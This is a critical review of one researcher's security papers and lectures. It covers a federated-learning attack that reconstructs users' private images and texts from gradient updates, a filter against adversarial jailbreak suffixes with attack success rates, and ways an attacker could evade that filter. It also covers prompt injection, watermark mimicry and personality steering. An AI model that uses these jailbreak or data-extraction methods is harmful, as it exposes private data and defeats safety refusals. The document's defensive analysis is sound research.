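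Khachaturov and Mullins calculated the measure for about a dozen ImageNet classifiers from the ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 families. They also calculated it for 19 smaller designs trained on each of two simpler image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then attacked the models with two methods that make small changes across an image, and separately with random noise. They scored each model by the share of its normal accuracy that it kept, so a model whose accuracy fell from 80% to 40% scored 0.5.

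Models with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their accuracy, but ResNet on ImageNet and the VGG family on the CIFAR datasets didn't fit the pattern well. The abstract describes a "near-linear" relationship, while the discussion calls these results "slightly mixed".

The strongest correlation comes from a separate experiment on adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images with the correct labels. Khachaturov and Mullins compared several kinds of training on three networks. Adding a technique called adversarial weight perturbation, with or without extra training data, lowered effective dimensionality by between 19% and 31% on average. Within each network, a straight line relating effective dimensionality to robustness accounted for at least 73% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.73). A drop of 10 in effective dimensionality went with a rise of about 5.5 percentage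 points in the share of accuracy kept. These figures leave out some outliers, mainly models that the researchers considered poorly trained, and the fit would probably be weaker with them.

This experiment cannot show that lower complexity makes a model robust. Adversarial training is designed to increase robustness, and if it also reduces effective dimensionality, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Model size could also explain the correlation among ordinary models, since larger ones tended to have lower effective dimensionality and to be slightly more robust. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. A better test would reduce effective dimensionality without using attacked images, hold size and ordinary accuracy constant, and check whether robustness improved.

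Robustness to one attack may also do little to protect a model against another. Gupta and colleagues tried their coloured rectangles on two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models. The rectangles fooled both models on every image, after an average of 243 tries for one and 381 for the other, fewer than an ordinary ResNet-50 needed. The researchers didn't measure effective dimensionality, but if adversarial training had lowered it in these models too, a low score would not have protected them from a few conspicuous marks. The measure looks more useful for comparing resistance to small changes spread across an image than for rating safety in general.

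### Recovering private data from federated learning

Federated learning lets many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Each device, such as a phone or hospital computer, calculates how the model should change to fit its own examples and sends only that update, called a gradient, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends out an improved model. But someone who sees an update may be able to reconstruct the private data used to compute it.

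Khachaturov worked on this problem as an academic adviser on Micha Nowak's master's thesis at the University of Würzburg. He is third of six authors on *QBI* (Nowak, Bott and colleagues, 2024). *QBI* describes an attack in which a dishonest server, or someone who intercepts the model on its way to a device, changes some of the model's parameters before the device starts training.

The attack exploits the way devices process examples in batches. If an artificial neuron in the altered layer responds to only one picture in a batch, its part of the update contains an exact copy of that picture, multiplied by a number the attacker can work out. If it responds to several, their copies blend together. The attacker therefore wants each neuron to respond to about one picture per batch, so in a batch of *B* pictures, it should respond to any given picture with probability 1/*B*.

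An earlier method, which Shumailov and Papernot helped develop, needed experiments to find a good setting. Nowak and colleagues calculate one directly by assuming the input values roughly follow a bell curve. They set each neuron's bias, a number added to its input, to Φ⁻¹(1/*B*) × √*M*, where *B* is the batch size, *M* is the number of input values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With a batch size of 20 and 10,000 input values, the bias is about −164.5, low enough that only an unusually strong match makes the neuron respond.

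With 200 neurons and batches of 20 ImageNet pictures, the attack recovered 82.5% of the pictures perfectly, compared with 35.5% for the earlier method. The researchers' formula puts the best possible result at about 98%, and the attack falls short of that because real pictures don't match its assumptions. Larger batches gave more protection. With 1,000 neurons, the recovery rate was 96.6% for batches of 20 but 42.7% for batches of 200. The attack also worked on film reviews, recovering 72.8% of the texts in batches of 200, compared with 25.5% for the earlier method. The abstract mentions gains of up to 60% on these reviews, but the largest gain in the paper's results table is about 48 percentage points.

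Some common network components, including ones that discard part of the input before it reaches the altered layer, prevent perfect recovery. Nowak and colleagues also propose a defence that runs on the user's device. It counts how many examples activated each neuron and, if only a few did, deletes most of that neuron's update before sending the rest. For a neuron activated by a single example, it keeps about 0.25% of the values.

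In their tests, this cut the share of perfectly recoverable examples to zero, though an attacker might still learn something from a partial copy. The defence also throws away information that the shared model could have learned from. The researchers found little or no harm to training in early checks, but they say the defence needs testing on a wider range of models and data.

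## What defences and policies has he proposed?

Besides the defence in *QBI*, Khachaturov and his co-authors have proposed a filter for malicious prompts, changes to watermarks, and identity checks for large social-media accounts. His 2026 lectures are the best record of his own opinions.

### Filtering out adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt to override a model's safeguards. It often looks like gibberish, with broken words, punctuation and scraps of code run together. Attackers find suffixes by computer search, and some work on many requests and several models. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, describe a filter that removes them before the prompt reaches the model:

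1. A program called Segment Any Text splits the prompt into pieces of about a sentence each. It doesn't depend on punctuation, which suffixes often scramble.
2. BERT, a small language model, labels each piece as ordinary or suspicious.
3. Two rules correct likely mistakes. If a single suspicious piece has ordinary pieces on both sides, the filter relabels it as ordinary. It also spares any piece that consists only of the word "question" or "answer".
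4. The filter deletes the remaining suspicious pieces and passes on the rest. Developers can also set it to raise a warning instead.

If someone asks how to build a bomb and adds a suffix, the filter tries to delete the suffix without judging whether the question is harmful. It then sends the question on to the model, which should refuse as usual. The model needs no change, so the filter can work with models available only through a company's online service. The filter's two components add about 387 million parameters and need 1.7 GB of graphics memory. But the filter is only useful if the model already refuses harmful requests. Khachaturov and Mullins left the Vicuna models out of their tests because these complied with 53.5% of the harmful requests without any suffix.

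The researchers trained BERT to distinguish attack suffixes from ordinary instructions, using 419,429 known suffixes and 52,000 instructions. For the main test, they took 620 harmful requests from two standard collections and generated 20 suffixes for each with the attack programs AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus. They counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 worked.

| Protected model | Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter |
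|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The abstract reports an attack success rate below 4% after filtering, which is wrong for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter removed most of a suffix but left the words "involves grammar", which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's poor safety training, which is partly fair, but the filter also often makes mistakes. It removed exactly the suffix in 76.4% of cases and deleted the entire prompt in 2.9%.

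The filter had little effect on ordinary prompts in three of the five tests, where scores changed by no more than 1.5%. Scores fell by between 3.0% and 5.1% on the other two, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which use short or incomplete passages that the filter may have misclassified as suffixes. A 5% loss would matter to many developers, though Khachaturov and Mullins call the overall effect minimal.

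### Would it stop an attacker who knew about it?

These tests don't show how well the filter would stop attacks designed to evade it. The attack programs came from the same family that had produced much of BERT's training data, so the filter had been trained on similar suffixes. The researchers also tried two techniques designed to evade an older type of filter, which flags text that is improbable according to a language model. On 50 requests to GPT-3.5, these techniques succeeded about 80% of the time without the new filter and 16% to 18% of the time with it.

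An attacker who knew how the new filter works could search for suffixes that read like normal English, as "involves grammar" did by accident. The attacker could also put an ordinary sentence after a short suffix, so that the first correction rule relabels the suffix as harmless. Khachaturov and Mullins justify that rule by arguing that suffixes rarely work in the middle of a prompt, but they didn't test attackers who search for ones that do. They planned to release the filter's trained models, which would let attackers practise on their own copy.

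The filter's main advantage over other defences is that it needs less computation. SmoothLLM, which changes a prompt at random and checks whether the model's behaviour changes, runs the protected model between 2 and 20 times per prompt. Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of the prompt in turn and examines what remains, needs even more computation but has a mathematical guarantee for attacks up to a certain length. Llama Guard classifies whole requests as harmful or not, so it doesn't depend on finding a suffix, but it has 7 billion parameters. Other researchers, including Lei Yu and colleagues in 2025, train the model itself to resist attacks, but this training has to be repeated for every new model.

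Khachaturov and Mullins didn't run any of these defences on their own test prompts, so it's unclear which would stop the most attacks. They recommend using their filter as one of several layers, perhaps as a first check that uses little compute and sends suspicious prompts to a slower defence.

### How a watermark can spread

In a common text-watermarking scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the last few words determine which next words are "favoured". The model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would, and a detector with the key counts them.

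Suppose each word in unmarked text has a 50% chance of being favoured. A 200-word text would then contain about 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. A text with 120 favoured words is 20 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations above that average. Unmarked text would score that high only about 0.3% of the time, so a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would flag the text as watermarked.

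That calculation assumes the writer hasn't copied from the watermarked model. Suppose three-quarters of the model's words are favoured, and someone copies 80 words from the model and adds 120 of their own. On average, 60 of the copied words will be favoured, as will 60 of their own by chance, for a total of 120, so the detector will attribute the text to the model. The real effect is weaker, because a copied word carries the mark only if the writer also copies the words just before it.

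Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking*, call this effect "mimicry". Khachaturov ran all the experiments, and Shumailov and Sumanth Dathathri of Google DeepMind advised. The team set up conversations between a watermarked and an unwatermarked model, using small Guanco models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and set the detector to a 1% false-alarm rate. When they joined five replies from the unwatermarked model, the detector wrongly flagged 10.2% to 18.2% of the resulting texts under the Kirchenbauer scheme and 6.0% to 8.4% under a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner.

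Much of this seems to have been repetition. In the paper's sample conversations, the small models repeat whole sentences from each other, such as remarks about a glass of wine and a good book. When the unwatermarked participant was GPT-4o, a more capable model, the detector flagged at most 2.5% of its text, and usually less than 2%. The researchers suggest that larger models are less likely to repeat phrases from a prompt.

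The researchers didn't test whether people pick up a watermark. They took long public chatbot conversations and ran the human side through Binoculars, software that estimates whether a text is machine-written without looking for a watermark. More of the human side looked machine-written as the conversations went on. People may have been adapting their language or pasting in text that a model had written. Khachaturov reports mimicry in the abstract of *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* but doesn't mention that it largely disappeared with GPT-4o.

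Even a modest rise in false alarms could be serious if a school or court treated a watermark as proof. A company could also be blamed for text from a competitor's model. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest ignoring phrases that already appeared in the other side's messages, which removed the effect in their test. But a teacher checking an essay is unlikely to have the conversation that preceded it. They also recommend stricter detection thresholds and making the choice of favoured words depend on a longer run of earlier words. Using a longer run makes accidental copying less likely to carry the watermark, but also makes the watermark easier to destroy by editing.

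*Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) addresses the related problem of texts that mix unmarked passages with passages carrying different watermarks. The method tries to identify, word by word, whether a watermark is present and which key produced it. This could help an investigator see that the watermarks are concentrated in a few borrowed phrases, but it wouldn't show who added those phrases.

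### Tiered anonymity

Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) argue in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* that governments should legally require social-media platforms to adopt tiered anonymity to curb AI-generated misinformation. Roxanne Schnyder, of the Institute of Criminology, and Khachaturov contributed equally to the paper.

They are worried that one person can now produce convincing fake videos and large amounts of persuasive text, and that recommendation systems can show a post to millions of people within minutes. The law, they say, treats an anonymous account with ten followers the same as one with ten million. Under their proposal, a platform would give each account a "reach score" based on figures such as followers, views and shares:

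| Tier | Typical accounts | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal diaries, hobby groups | Ordinary platform rules, with no identity check |
| 2 | Niche influencers, local news pages | Private proof of legal identity and a delay of minutes before posting |
| 3 | Celebrities, national media brands | Independent fact-checking before wide distribution, with a public record of corrections |

They leave the exact thresholds to later work. Each platform would set its own, perhaps by ranking its active users, and a single viral post could move an account up a tier. The platform would hold the identity records, and national digital identity systems could help verify users. Outside fact-checkers, assisted by machine learning, would review posts by third-tier accounts that make political, health or financial claims.

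Ordinary users would keep their pseudonyms, and people in the second tier would still appear under theirs in public. But the proposal would let users hide or demote posts from the first tier, so someone who stayed anonymous could lose part of their audience.

Khachaturov and colleagues cite Reddit as evidence that tiered anonymity is practical, because its volunteer moderators add stricter rules as their communities grow. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of their main examples restricts newcomers, whom tiered anonymity would leave alone. That example is a minimum "karma" score, a measure of how other users have voted on someone's posts. Reddit's question-and-answer forum r/IAmA is a closer match, since moderators there can check a host's identity privately and let them keep a pseudonym. Neither example shows that identity checks reduce misinformation.

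### Would it work, and would it be safe?

The second tier would create large stores of identity documents, which hackers and governments would both want. The proposed safeguards include encryption, access records, limits on what data platforms collect and deadlines for deleting it. These would reduce the damage from a breach, but platforms would have to reveal a user's identity quickly when a court ordered it. Some person or system must therefore be able to decrypt the records, and an attacker could target that person or system.

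Identity rules have had discouraging results in practice. South Korea required users of major websites to verify their real names, until its Constitutional Court struck the rule down for violating freedom of expression. According to Khachaturov and colleagues, later research found no measurable reduction in online harm. They blame the rule's breadth and argue that their proposal would affect far fewer people. China has a rule closer to their proposal, which requires real-name registration for certain accounts with more than 500,000 followers. Some users closed their accounts because they feared surveillance.

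To protect dissidents, the proposal calls for judges to oversee requests for a user's identity, for a high standard of proof, and for a way to challenge disclosure. Those protections depend on independent courts, which dissidents often don't have. Whistleblowers in democracies would also face a problem, because a successful leak could push a small account over the threshold.

Someone could avoid the checks by spreading a message across thousands of small fake accounts. Khachaturov and colleagues cite AI-run networks of such accounts as part of the danger, and they acknowledge that people might use bots to keep their reach scores low. But they don't explain how a platform would detect accounts acting together. Identity checks would also do little about false claims from celebrities and politicians who already post under their own names, so the proposal would have to rely on fact-checking there.

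Platforms may resist the cost, and users may move to services with looser rules. To address this, the paper proposes that the EU, Britain and the United States make compliance a condition of doing business, for example by restricting app-store listings. Britain's Online Safety Act already requires the largest services to offer adults optional identity verification, which the paper would make compulsory above a certain reach.

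American law is the hardest obstacle, because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest withholding some legal immunity for users' posts from platforms that don't adopt the tiers. They argue that a rule based on reach would be neutral about what people say. But the third tier singles out political, health and financial claims, so it isn't neutral.

### Adjusting a model's personality

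Florian Hoppe, a visiting master's student whom Khachaturov supervised, led a project on changing a language model's behaviour while it runs. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) describes controls for five personality traits from psychology, including extraversion and agreeableness.

A model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. For each trait, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell activations for "high" examples from those for "low" ones. This gave a direction, *v*, in which the trait increases. They then added *αv* to the activations as the model wrote, where *α* is the slider setting. A negative *α* reduces the trait.

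Moving several sliders at once causes problems because the first change makes the activations differ from those the next classifier was trained on. Hoppe and colleagues therefore train the classifiers in sequence, each on activations that the earlier sliders have already shifted by random amounts.

The researchers tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. GPT-4 scored Llama's answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. Extraversion rose from 3.50 to 4.20 and neuroticism from 2.88 to 4.1, while agreeableness fell from 4.00 to 2.62. Sliders trained separately had much less effect. The new method still raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by 46%, just under their limit of 50%. Scores on two tests of truthfulness and common sense didn't change.

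This lets developers adjust a model's behaviour without retraining it, and gives them some insight into how the model represents that behaviour. For instance, the directions for extraversion and openness overlapped heavily until the researchers trained them in sequence. But each direction may partly capture a writing style, such as cheerful vocabulary, and short questionnaire answers can't show whether the change would last through a long conversation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Hoppe and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They warn that someone could use it to make an open-weight model more deceptive or toxic, though they didn't test this.

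### What he says in his own name

*Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (Khachaturov, 2026) sets out his own views more directly than his joint papers do. It is a set of four lectures that he wrote to supplement Cambridge's first-year course on software and security engineering, and it draws heavily on Anderson's teaching. His main message is that programmers should treat an AI tool as an unreliable component and check what it produces.

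Khachaturov thinks code from AI systems is dangerous partly because it looks professional. He cites a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. The study is now old, so it is weak evidence of how secure current models' code is.

In the same lecture, he argues that developers cannot patch prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Current models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, and he says they cannot reliably tell the two apart. If he is right, a filter like his own can block some attacks but cannot remove the underlying weakness. He also tells students that adversarial suffixes are a real threat, but that the most common use of such tricks at the time was to deter AI scraping and misuse. For example, a teacher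 might hide an instruction in an assignment that makes a chatbot include a strange word in its answer, though he calls this defence fragile.

Khachaturov's preferred solution is to limit what AI-written code can do. He recommends running it in isolation, with no access to files or the network unless someone grants it. Where possible, he wants the AI to supply a mathematical proof that its program meets a specification, so that a computer can reject the program if the proof fails. He acknowledges that the specification may be wrong. He is more pessimistic about proving properties of the AI model, which he suggests is intractable when the boundary between success and failure is fractal, meaning irregular at every scale.

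Khachaturov argues that companies often use a "human in the loop" to protect themselves legally. An employee who approves hundreds of automated decisions can't realistically catch every error, but may still take the blame. He wants accountability to stay with people and companies, and discusses a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false refund information from its chatbot. In the slides, he takes no position on whether AI could cause human extinction or whether developers should slow down.

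He expects insurers to drive improvements, an idea he takes from Anderson. He predicts that as liability law becomes clearer, premiums for unverified AI code will rise sharply and insurers will demand evidence of testing. He also expects them to ask for records of human review, which could encourage the box-ticking he criticises earlier in the same lecture.
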